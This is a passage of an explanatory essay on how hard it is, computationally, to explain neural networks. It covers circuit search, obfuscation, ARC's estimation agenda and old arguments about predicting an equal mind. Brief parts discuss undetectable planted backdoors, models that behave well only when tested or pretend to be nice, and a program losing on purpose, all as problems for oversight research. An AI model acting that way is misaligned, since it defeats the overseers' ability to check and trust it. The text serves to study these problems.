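The amount of computation needed to explain a network depends heavily on which inputs the explanation must cover. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in small image networks in two ways. One tested each candidate circuit on sampled inputs. The other used a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on how far the circuit's output can differ from the network's anywhere in a small region around an input. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, sampling took 0.31 seconds per circuit and the verifier took 612 seconds, about 2,000 times as long. The circuits were of similar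 size, about 13 neurons against 16, but only 19% of those found by sampling stayed close to the network throughout the region. On the three other image sets, between 10% and 47% did.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) describes a digit classifier that reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven of the blocks are enough to determine all its answers on 510 test images, but 15 are needed across all 4.3 billion combinations. Simas found the four extra blocks without trying every combination because the classifier is a decision tree. Its leaves divide the combinations into boxes with one answer each, so comparing pairs of boxes is enough. For an arbitrary compact program, checking that even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete.

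Examples alone can be a poor way to determine what a network computes. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) considers how many labelled examples it takes to rule out every other function that a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, could compute with a given design. For some functions a manageable number is enough, but adding one attention head to the design can make the number exponential, even though the function is the same.

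An explanation is much easier to find when it only has to hold on average over a fixed list of inputs. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) look for a set of features that preserves a model's answers with at least a chosen probability, averaged over the list. Their method starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers the average least, stopping when any further removal would take the average below the target. With 60 features, this takes at most 1,830 computations of the average. The method works because adding a feature never lowers the average, so if no single feature can be removed without missing the target, no group can be either. For a single input, adding a feature can lower the probability, and the search becomes NP-hard for neural networks.

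This is compatible with the finding by Adolfi and colleagues that explanations covering everything are harder than explanations of one case. They required a circuit to work on every possible input, while Bassan and colleagues allow exceptions and consider only a list of examples. The regulator could therefore efficiently find which details usually matter among last year's applicants, but a rejected applicant wouldn't learn from this which details mattered in their own case.

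### The shortest equivalent program

An ideal explanation might be the shortest program that behaves exactly like the network. For programs in general, no method can always find the shortest equivalent, even if it only has to handle programs that always halt.

Suppose such a method existed. For any program q, we could write a program p that receives a number n, runs q for n steps, and outputs "yes" if q has halted by then and "no" otherwise. Program p always halts, and it outputs "no" for every n exactly when q runs forever. The shortest programs that always output "no" form a fixed, finite list. We could then tell whether q ever halts by applying the method to p and checking whether the result is on that list. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

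A network with a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs avoids this obstacle. In principle, someone could compare every smaller network, with weights of limited precision, with the original on every input, but this can take too much work. If a network outputs "no" on every input, its smallest equivalent ignores its inputs and outputs "no". An efficient way to find smallest equivalents would therefore reveal whether any input gets a "yes", which is an NP-complete problem for MLPs. Deciding whether an equivalent of at most a given size exists has the form of a Σ₂ᵖ problem, since some candidate within that size must match the original on every input. Christopher Umans proved that the same problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even for a simple kind of logical formula.

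Sometimes an explanation of a network has to be far larger than the network. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied simplified transformers that read a text of any length and accept or reject it. For some of these transformers, any equivalent formula in a standard logic for describing sequences must be exponentially larger, and so must any equivalent recurrent network (an older design that reads one symbol at a time). Under standard assumptions, checking whether two of these transformers accept the same texts takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The proof relies on transformers that can count up to 2^(2^N), which requires astronomically long texts. A chatbot with a limit on its text length never processes texts that long, so this result is weaker evidence about real systems than it first appears.

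### Weights that no efficient reader could explain

The results above do not rule out a reader who does well on almost every network. Cryptography provides a way to deliberately produce programs that such a reader would fail to understand.

Boaz Barak and colleagues introduced indistinguishability obfuscation in 2001. An indistinguishability obfuscator takes a circuit of logic gates and outputs another that behaves the same. It guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient method can do much better than chance at telling which of them the obfuscator started from.

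For example, one loan circuit might compare an applicant's income with a threshold. Another of the same size might first infer the applicant's religion from the postcode, then choose between two branches that both apply that same income test. The circuits make identical decisions through different computations. After obfuscation, an auditor could not efficiently determine which one the bank had used. Anyone could then convert the obfuscated circuit into the weights of a ReLU network without losing this guarantee.

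The guarantee doesn't cover everything. Anyone can still run the network, so sampling works as well as before. A program that replaced every circuit with the first of its smallest equivalents, in some fixed order, would satisfy the definition perfectly, because circuits with the same behaviour would all become identical. So the definition allows an obfuscated circuit to reveal anything that every equivalent circuit of that size would reveal. Barak and colleagues also proved that no obfuscator can meet the stronger standard of ensuring, for every program, that the code reveals nothing beyond what running it does.

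For almost two decades, nobody knew how to build indistinguishability obfuscation without relying on heuristics or newly invented assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction from four assumptions that cryptographers considered well founded. In the version that Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) published, it works for all circuits of polynomial size, and the assumptions are roughly these:

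- Nobody can efficiently solve large systems of linear equations in which every answer contains a small error.
- The same is true if most answers are exact and a small fraction are wrong.
- Some generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits.
- A certain problem is hard in the mathematical groups used for some elliptic-curve cryptography.

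Each assumption must hold even against attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. A thesis on these results, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Studied Assumptions*, includes a later proof that doesn't need the first assumption. No one has proved any of the assumptions, and a large quantum computer would break the last one. If they are true, some networks have weights from which no efficient reader can work out how the network reaches its outputs.

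Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a network can plant a backdoor in it that no efficient inspection will detect.

### How much the worst case matters

Critics reply that these results concern the worst case. The hardness proofs construct networks whose weights encode a difficult puzzle, and obfuscators are designed to scramble programs. Ordinary training does neither, and it fits data with a lot of structure, much of which people already have words for.

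The reply is logically correct, as it was for the hierarchy theorem, and Barceló and colleagues list their focus on worst cases as a limitation. Researchers also sometimes do well on problems that are hard in theory. Wäldchen points out that finding good weights is computationally hard in general, yet the usual training method reliably succeeds. Adolfi and colleagues note that when a circuit search is NP-complete, researchers can translate it into a logic puzzle and use solvers that handle many large puzzles well. This approach doesn't work for the Σ₂ᵖ-complete version, in which the circuit has to match the network on every input.

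Adolfi and colleagues allow that training might produce a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the experiments so far are evidence against this. Hadad and colleagues studied MNIST networks trained in the ordinary way, and four out of five circuits found by sampling failed on inputs close to those used to find them. The verifier did find reliable circuits in those networks, so the difficulty was the amount of computation required. Verifiers are still too slow for the largest models.

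Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested explanations of small language models from five families. Researchers often explain such models by training a second network to imitate part of the model using features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer, the two lists shared between 27% and 70% of their combined features, depending on the model and the type of second network. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 5% and 38%. Part of this instability comes from the models being explained, since GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the one-word swaps.

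A network's design may affect how hard it is to explain more than its size does. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) looked for three types of circuit in six language models. In some of these models, attention heads share part of their calculations, which reduces the resources needed to run the model. The circuits in those models were concentrated in one or two heads and stayed the same from input to input. In models of similar size without this sharing, the circuits were spread out and changed with the input. This supports the critics for some trained networks and counts against them for others. The study covered only a few narrow behaviours. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while behaviour spanning many tokens remains hard to analyse.

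The claim that training isn't designed to hide anything is a better answer to the obfuscation result than to the others. There is no known reason for ordinary training to produce an obfuscated program by accident. But someone could put one into a network on purpose, which is why ARC wants to watch the training as well as read the finished weights. A network can also be hard to explain when nobody has hidden anything, because ordinary training rewards correct outputs, not readability.

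Some researchers therefore try to build networks whose structure makes them easier to explain. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) modifies transformers so that a solver can check narrow claims about their circuits, such as the claim that a circuit makes the same decisions as a short reference program on every input in a stated range. If the claim is false, the solver can return an input on which their decisions differ.

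## The case that a network's structure lets its behaviour be worked out without running it

A regulator who wants to know how often the bank's network rejects people with spotless records can run it on many invented applicants and count the rejections. ARC's researchers think there should always be another way, because the reasons for a network's average behaviour lie in its structure. They think an algorithm given those reasons should be able to estimate the average at least as accurately as counting would, with no more computation. The hardness results about exact counts and smallest explanations don't contradict this, because ARC only claims that good estimates are possible.

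### Three rare conditions

ARC cares most about failures that are too rare to turn up in tests. It would like to train an AI model against a detector, a second program that labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. One process would search for kinds of input that make catastrophes more likely, while another would adjust the model to make them less likely. Both would need an estimate of the current probability of a catastrophe, but sampling gives only a rough upper limit until a catastrophe happens.

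Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for one output in 10^18, so one would expect a single example in about 10^18 runs. Someone who had learned from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions were independent could estimate each condition's probability from about a million runs and multiply the results, using about 3 million runs in total.

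The saving comes entirely from knowing that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and multiplying their probabilities would give a result too low by a factor of a trillion.

### Deduction instead of induction

Sampling is a form of induction because it relies on untested inputs resembling tested ones. A mechanistic estimate is supposed to be deductive. Mike Winer, who described ARC's research in 2026, says the working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour looks like seen behaviour. The rule also applies to the parts of a network, so seeing two neurons active together on 100 inputs does not justify concluding that they usually are.

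Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network with n yes-or-no inputs outputs 0 on average, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information should output 100/2^n, because it has learned about those 100 inputs and nothing about the rest. If the network always outputs 1, this estimate is badly wrong. ARC answers that such a network has a reason for always outputting 1, and that the estimator should get the right answer once it receives that reason. The estimator avoids generalising from tested inputs because training might produce a model that behaves well whenever it is tested and differently otherwise.

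Winer's own example scores a whole number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats (6 = 2 × 3), and −1 if it has an odd number (12 = 2 × 2 × 3). The task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2^30, which is about a billion. If a random check of 1,000 of them finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator could start from the presumption that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. It would count the surplus of 40 only for the numbers checked, treat the rest as averaging zero, and output 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

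If the scores behave like a billion coin flips, their true average is typically about 0.00003 from zero, while an estimate from a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03. The mechanistic estimate is therefore about a thousand times more accurate, although both methods checked the same numbers. The mechanistic estimate would do badly if either presumption were false. Mathematicians proved the first long ago, and according to Winer, the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

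### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle turns this hope into something close to a mathematical conjecture. Let M be a network whose inputs x are strings of zeros and ones. An estimator G receives the network's weights, some advice about their structure, and a tolerance ε. In ARC's first version, every network design has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has advice no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, such that for every ε:

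1. G runs in time of order Time(M)/ε², which is the time that 1/ε² forward passes take.
2. Its squared error, (G − E[M(x)])², is at most ε² × Var[M(x)], where E is the average over all inputs and Var is the variance.
3. G is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, G gets as much time as 10,000 runs take and must be as accurate as an estimate from those runs would typically be.

Suppose a rough analysis predicts that a yes-or-no network with 100 inputs answers yes half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. That gap is far too big to be luck if the network really makes 2^100 unrelated decisions, so ARC argues that some structure must explain it. For example, different parts of the network may share inputs. In the formula "(a and b) and (b and c)", each bracket is true a quarter of the time. Treating the brackets as independent gives 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8 because both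 use b. Advice that points out this sharing makes it possible to correct the estimate without any runs.

Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter. The network then makes just 1,024 different decisions, and a 49% share of yeses could easily be luck. The advice identifies the inputs that matter, so the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs just to detect the gap between 49% and 50%. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator would check half the combinations and assume that the rest split evenly. That is only slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC promises only to match sampling in general. It hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones, because they have so much structure.

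The first version has a loophole. The advice could simply contain the network's average output, and G could copy it. ARC closed the loophole by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. The advice has to be fixed before anyone picks c at random, and G must then estimate the average over x for that context. The error condition becomes

E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]].

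In the bank's case, c might be 60 yes-or-no details about an applicant and x the remaining details. To list the rejection rate for every c, the advice would need about 10^18 entries, far more than the network has weights. G may still fail on some contexts. If M were a network that could run any program written in c, G would have to understand every program without advice to be right every time.

G doesn't have to check that its advice is true. ARC considered a version with checkable advice, but that version multiplies G's running time by the number of weights. For a model with a trillion weights, every estimate would take a trillion times longer.

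ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", the principle's third condition. Without that condition, the principle would be almost trivial, because ordinary sampling meets the other two on average with no advice. Avoiding random choices is only a rough test of whether an estimator is mechanistic, because a mechanistic estimator may still choose at random which cases to examine, as in the example of prime factors. Without a formal definition, nobody can yet prove or refute the whole principle, but researchers can test a particular estimator against sampling on a particular kind of network.

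The talk *Low probability estimation*, by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. The definition would be unusual because the advice may be as long and unreadable as the weights. A person would ask the estimator a question and get a number. If a chess program sometimes lost on purpose, the estimator would output a lower chance of winning in the positions where the program does this, but it would never explain in words that the program was losing on purpose.

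### No coincidences

The argument about the 49% network assumes a general principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. A real example is that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are in a certain sense more common than those that leave 1, and mathematicians have an informal argument for why.

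Some coincidences need no reason beyond luck. Hilton wants to measure a coincidence by the length of the statement that describes it. There are 1,024 possible statements of ten bits, so if each had a 1% chance of being true, about ten would be true by luck. Another reason is needed only if far more than ten turn out to be true.

ARC made part of this precise in a conjecture that Eric Neyman set out in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are built from logic gates that never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits, and it is "lucky" if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

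A random circuit is very unlikely to be lucky. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs behave as though they were random, each has a chance of 2^(−n) of ending in n zeros too, so the chance that none does is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, that is about 1 in 10^445. Yet lucky circuits exist, such as the one that flips every bit, so that zeros at the end become ones. The reason for its luck is obvious, and the conjecture is that every lucky circuit has a reason that can be written down briefly and checked quickly. Formally, the conjecture is that there is an efficient checker that takes a circuit and a piece of advice. For every lucky circuit, some advice of reasonable (polynomial) length would make the checker accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice would.

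Without the 1% allowance, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, meaning that every "no" answer to an NP question would have evidence that is easy to check. Most complexity theorists think that is false. The allowance lets the checker accept a plausible reason in place of a proof. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern has about a 37% chance of being lucky. Some circuits like this are lucky for no further reason, so the checker has to accept that description for all of them, including the unlucky ones.

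ARC's earlier attempts at a conjecture failed. One was about ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. Many random circuits give the same output on every input, so this property is no great coincidence, and a checker could do well without any advice by trying a few inputs.

### How good is the evidence for the conjecture?

There is little direct evidence. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments, the structure of small lucky circuits was so obvious that anyone looking at them could see why they were lucky. This is encouraging, but small circuits have few ways to be lucky for subtle reasons. Most of the support comes from the history of mathematics, where people usually have eventually found explanations for striking patterns.

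David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, is less impressed by that record. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he offers the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample to the general principle. The conjecture says that for every multiple of four, a square table of that size can be filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. When Matolcsi wrote, mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers had failed to find a simple argument for it. ARC was therefore committed to the view that the conjecture was false or had a simple explanation that everybody had missed. Matolcsi calls this an awkward foundation for a plan to make AI safe.

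The conjecture about circuits may also be a stronger claim than it appears. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger versions. Anyone who accepts that assumption but doubts the stronger versions therefore has to doubt the original too.

Even a proof would leave two gaps, because the conjecture is about logic circuits with random gates rather than neural networks, and it doesn't cover how to find the advice. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step towards closing the first gap. They proposed replacing the circuits with neural networks that have random weights, and luck with the property that no input from a chosen set gives an output whose numbers are all negative. This is an outrageous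 coincidence only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, so they worked out when that happens.

The answer depends on the non-linear function σ between the layers. Suppose two inputs have correlation k at one layer. In a very wide network with suitably scaled random weights, their correlation at the next layer is

C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²],

where z is a random number from the standard bell curve and the coefficients a depend only on σ. The first coefficient, a₀, is the average value of σ(z). If it isn't zero, then even two unrelated inputs become correlated. With ReLU, they reach a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, and further layers push it towards 1, so a deep random network treats nearly all inputs alike. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from ReLU makes the average zero. A small correlation then shrinks by about a quarter at every layer,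 and the outputs become nearly independent.

The result relies on an approximation for wide networks, and for most choices of σ the width must grow exponentially with the depth. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true, but they would count its truth as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network. If the conjecture is false, networks that nobody can decipher may be common, and ARC has said it might then change direction.

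### Watching the training

A regulator can't use a reason that takes too long to find, so ARC has a second version of the matching sampling principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm starts from a random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data, and outputs the final weights. A second algorithm, the explainer, gets the same seed and outputs the advice. The explainer is allowed as much time as training took, up to a constant factor. The estimator then has to match sampling on average over both seeds and contexts.

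Since the explainer has the seed, it can follow every step of training and add to the advice whenever training adds structure to the weights. ARC hopes to avoid the problem of obfuscation this way. In the earlier example of the two loan circuits, an auditor who had watched the bank build its circuit would have seen the original before the scrambling. Winer expects reliable oversight to require monitoring training, and suggests adding each fact to the advice as soon as the model learns it.

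The explainer can also have information that it couldn't prove later. A training algorithm might try a million random settings of the weights and keep the one with the highest average output. The final weights may contain nothing that explains why the average is high. Because the explainer has access to the selection process, it can record that the average is unusually high by luck, but the estimator has to accept this without proof. This differs from the Alignment Research Center's earlier view. Its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treated finding explanations as a search with an easily computed objective, provided that there was a formal definition of an explanation and a way to verify one.

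ARC's best guess is that the advice would be some form of compression. In a network with ten identical layers, an estimator that treated the layers as unrelated could be badly wrong. Pointing out that they are identical corrects the mistake and also cuts the description of the network to a tenth of its length. If every misleading structure could be compressed like this, researchers would only need an estimator for networks that can't be compressed. They could then apply it to the short description of any other network. ARC says it is unclear whether an explainer could find the short description as fast as training finds the weights.

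In practice, companies often build new models by training an old one further, and an explainer that missed the original training would have missed most of the structure. Matolcsi thinks ARC might have to ask such a company to train the model from scratch.

### Facts with no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi's main objection is that some of what a network does has no explanation in its weights. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, but an explainer that looks only at the network has to accept this as a brute fact about the training text. If it may also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, its explanation gives no protection against a model that only pretends to behave nicely. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts an explainer may accept without explaining them.

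He also worried about wasted effort. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. An explainer rewarded for deeper explanations could use up its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never used, before it reached anything dangerous. He thought that deciding what is worth explaining was essential and extremely hard. He put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about 0%, and said his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. He admitted that this sounded overconfident, but said that with so much at stake, he would have talked himself back into the job if his estimate had been any higher.

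Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, replied in 2026 under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the plan had changed and ARC no longer accepts brute facts about anything that is purely a matter of computation. For example, the program and the rules determine how much less often a chess program wins against a given opponent after losing its queen. An estimator should therefore be able to work this out more accurately than someone could by playing many games. If ARC fails at this, Christiano wrote, it can't excuse the failure by calling the result an empirical regularity.

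The new plan also removes the need to choose what to explain. A network with a trillion weights should have a single piece of advice, about a trillion numbers long, that works for typical questions about the network. An unusually specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question. The advice leaves out details that have no structure behind them, and the estimator handles more of these the longer it runs.

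This answers the objection about wasted effort by making the task bigger, since the explainer has to capture every structure and so doesn't need to know which ones matter. Christiano concedes that the changes make the plan look much more ambitious, and says that they move the difficulty to its earlier steps. But they also make it easier to tell whether the plan is failing.

So far, there is no complete example of finding structure and turning it into advice. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC's successes, including its estimates for wide MLPs with random weights, come from problems with no learned structure, which therefore need no advice. The closest to an exception is a network with one very wide middle layer, in which only the last set of weights is trained.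 The advice consists of tables of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial, and ARC believes an explainer could learn them during training. When ARC described this work in 2025, it was still looking for an efficient way to add up the long series that turns those tables into an estimate.

In earlier work on real language models, ARC tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs. These methods beat plain sampling, as Hilton reports in *Low probability estimation*, but lost to methods that search for inputs that trigger those outputs.

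### Inputs from the real world

The principle assumes that the inputs are random strings or come from some other known source. A bank's applicants don't come from such a source, so no analysis of the weights could reveal how many applicants own a house or, in Winer's example, how often people ask a chatbot for homework help instead of relationship advice.

ARC replies that it would learn about the inputs inductively, from samples, and work out mechanistically what the network does with them. Winer justifies this split by arguing that training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nobody has shaped the world to do so, unless someone has tampered with the data.

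Suppose applicants' incomes follow a bell curve whose spread is known but whose average isn't, and the network rejects everyone whose income is more than three standard deviations below average, which is about one applicant in 740. The regulator could estimate the rejection rate by running the network on a large sample of incomes and counting the rejections. Or it could use the sample only to estimate the average income, then calculate from the network's threshold how much of the curve lies below it. The second method's expected squared error is about 70 times smaller. If the threshold were at the average income, the error would be only about a third smaller.

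The large gain for rare cases depends on incomes following a bell curve that far from the average. If poor applicants are more common than the curve implies, the second method can be badly wrong, and a bigger sample won't correct the error. Christiano responds to this kind of worry by proposing to prefer the simplest facts about the data that account for the network's performance. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts such as "Obama follows Barack" gives little reason to adopt it. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a trained model, and Winer says ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

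Some dangerous inputs are also impossible to sample. A model might misbehave only when given the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number that nobody can yet factorise. ARC wants to be able to train even that behaviour away, which requires reasoning about inputs that no one can write down.

### The agenda since August 2026

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 and described its plan as two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be true, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so that if gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used in training) can produce a network, it can also produce the explanation. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant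 at about 10%, and thinks that if the plan will fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

For now, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on networks far smaller than a chatbot. It runs a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, on estimating the average output of random MLPs. It has also published AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks, and Christiano says that explaining those completely would be a huge milestone. Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that a catastrophic loss of control over AI could come "in the very near term", which would leave little time for either bet to succeed.

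## The case that a mind cannot fully model its equal

ARC would give its explainer far more computation than one run of the network takes. A mind that tries to model its equal has no such advantage, because the other mind can use just as much computation. Several thinkers have argued that the attempt must therefore fail. Some argue that the mind would run out of room, others that it would run out of time, and others that the attempt leads to a contradiction even with unlimited room and time.

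### Hayek's sorting machine

In his 1952 book *The Sensory Order*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argues that a brain perceives things by sorting them into classes. In his account, it explains an event by combining classes into a model that shows how the result would change if one part changed. Hayek claims that anything that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies, so no brain can fully explain itself or another brain of the same complexity.

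1. The complexity of an object is the number of headings under which the apparatus classifies it. An apple that a machine sorts by ten yes-or-no properties (red or not, bruised or not, and so on) has a complexity of 10.
2. The complexity of the apparatus is the number of kinds of object to which it can respond differently.
3. Objects with n yes-or-no properties come in 2^n kinds. To tell all the apples apart, the machine needs 2^10, or 1,024, different responses.
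4. Since 1,024 is more than 10, the machine is more complex than any apple.

The argument's first two steps use "complexity" in different senses. If it means the number of properties, the apple has ten and the machine needs only ten detectors. If it means the number of possible kinds, there are 1,024 kinds of apple and 1,024 responses. In either sense, the machine must be at least as complex as the apple but need not be more complex, so the argument doesn't rule out modelling an equal.

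One of Hayek's illustrations has a similar weakness. A calculator that shows numbers up to 999,999,999 can't display how many different calculations it can do, because 500 million pairs of numbers add up to 999,999,999 alone. That is true, but the calculator can add about 250,000,000,000,000,000 pairs in total, and that number would fit on two such displays side by side.

Hayek's better argument is that a machine can't sort all the sorters of its own kind. There are 2^1024 ways to divide 1,024 kinds of apple into two bins, so a machine with 1,024 responses can't respond differently to every possible two-bin sorter. But a mind can model one equal without being able to tell it apart from every other possible equal. A table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries fully describes any one of these sorters.

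A sounder version of the argument is about memory. Suppose two computers have M bits of memory each. A computer would need all M of its bits to record the other's exact state, whatever that state happened to be, so it would have no room left for a program to use the record. A smaller record can be enough if the other's memory is half empty or full of repetition, or if the two computers have a lot in common. For example, two copies of one chatbot have the same weights, so each would only need to record how the other's current state differs from its own.

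Hayek also argues that a complete account of how the mind pictures the world would have to include a picture of that picture, then a picture of that one, and so on forever. A mind that must store every level separately could never complete this account, but some programs print their own full text, so not every self-description requires infinitely many levels.

Paul Lewis (2017) reads Hayek's main argument against reducing the mental to the physical as computational. Caton (2025), in *Hayek and the Machines*, links the argument to Turing's proof about halting programs. The resemblance is loose, because Turing's proof derives a contradiction while Hayek's argument compares two counts.

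Hayek's conclusion is also narrower than it first appears. Most people can explain how clockwork turns the hands of a clock, though they can't say where the hands of a particular clock will be at a given moment. Hayek thinks people can similarly explain the general principle by which the brain works, but can't predict what a particular brain will do. He also says that people who understood the principle might build a machine that fully reproduced the brain's action and predicted what it would do. His limit therefore applies only to a brain working without such a machine.

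### Keeping a record up to date

Karl Popper, in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), argued that a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future states, even if it obeyed the deterministic laws of classical physics. One difficulty is that the machine must store a description of its present state before it can calculate. Storing the description changes the state, so the description is out of date as soon as it is complete. Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, has the same trouble when he takes a year to write about the first day of his life.

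A machine that describes a different machine avoids this problem, because writing the description changes only the machine writing it. The problem returns if the two machines describe each other. Whenever machine A updates its record of machine B, B's record of A becomes out of date, and when B corrects it, A's record of B becomes out of date. At least one record is always out of date, though perhaps only in details that don't matter.

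### The person who does the opposite

The philosopher Michael Scriven thought that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, however much psychologists learn. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a predictor and a person who wants to prove the predictor wrong, called the defier here. There are three conditions:

- The defier chooses rationally between at least two options.
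- The defier cares more about falsifying the prediction than about which option to take.
- The defier knows all the predictor's information and can work out what follows from it before the deadline.

Suppose the information correctly implies that the defier will choose tea. The defier works this out and chooses coffee, which contradicts the assumption. The same happens with every other option. Reversing the prediction at the last moment doesn't help the predictor, because the defier works out the final prediction, including any reversals.

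Scriven has answers to several objections. Someone might predict the defier's choice by watching the predictor, but the defier can defy this onlooker too if there are enough options. With two options, a predictor who says tea and an onlooker who says coffee can't both be wrong. In general, someone with n options can defy at most n − 1 people who all predict different things. Predicting frequencies instead of single choices is no safer, according to Scriven, because someone whom the predictor expects to choose from one half of the options r% of the time can do so (100 − r)% of the time. (That recipe fails when r is 50, and the defier then has to pick some other frequency.)

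Scriven compares the result to Gödel's theorem that every sufficiently strong system of arithmetic contains statements it can't prove. Learning more about the defier makes new predictions possible, but some will always be impossible.

### Who has time to finish?

The third condition gives the defier enough time to work out the prediction. Whether this is possible depends on how long the predictor takes, which may depend on how long the defier takes.

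Suppose a predictor and a defier are programs that have access to each other's code, and each takes three steps to simulate one step of the other. The predictor simulates the defier to predict whether it will output "yes" or "no". The defier simulates the predictor and outputs the opposite of its prediction. Either program outputs "no" if it runs out of time.

| Predictor's steps | Defier's steps | Result |
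|---|---|---|
| 3,100 | 1,000 | The defier runs out of time and outputs "no". The predictor sees this and correctly predicts "no". |
| 1,000 | 3,100 | The predictor runs out of time and guesses "no". The defier sees this and outputs "yes". |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Each has simulated only 333 steps of the other. Both output "no", so the guess is right by luck. |

A better method than simulation might take fewer steps, but no method lets both the predictor and the defier finish. If both did, the defier's output would have to match the correct prediction and also be its opposite.

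In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson object that Scriven's argument requires both a predictor with enough time to finish and a defier with enough time to finish against that predictor. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it was too slow. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both can have enough time at once the "Compatibility Premise". They see no reason to accept it, and consider the strange conclusion it leads to a good reason to reject it.

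They grant that for every predictor there could be a defier who defeats it. Scriven wanted the stronger claim that one defier could defeat every possible predictor. This doesn't follow, just as the fact that every number has a larger one doesn't mean that some number is larger than all the others.

Scriven could instead suppose that the defier may postpone the choice for as long as necessary, and so outlast any predictor with a fixed time limit. But if a defier can have unlimited time, so can a predictor. If either finished, the other could too, which would make the Compatibility Premise true. Otherwise both would calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

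This reply defeats Scriven's claim about human behaviour in general, but it does little to help someone predict an equal. Equals are in the last row of the table, where neither can finish and the predictor has to guess. The cause is an ordinary shortage of time. A faster computer would solve the problem, but the predictor would then be more than an equal.

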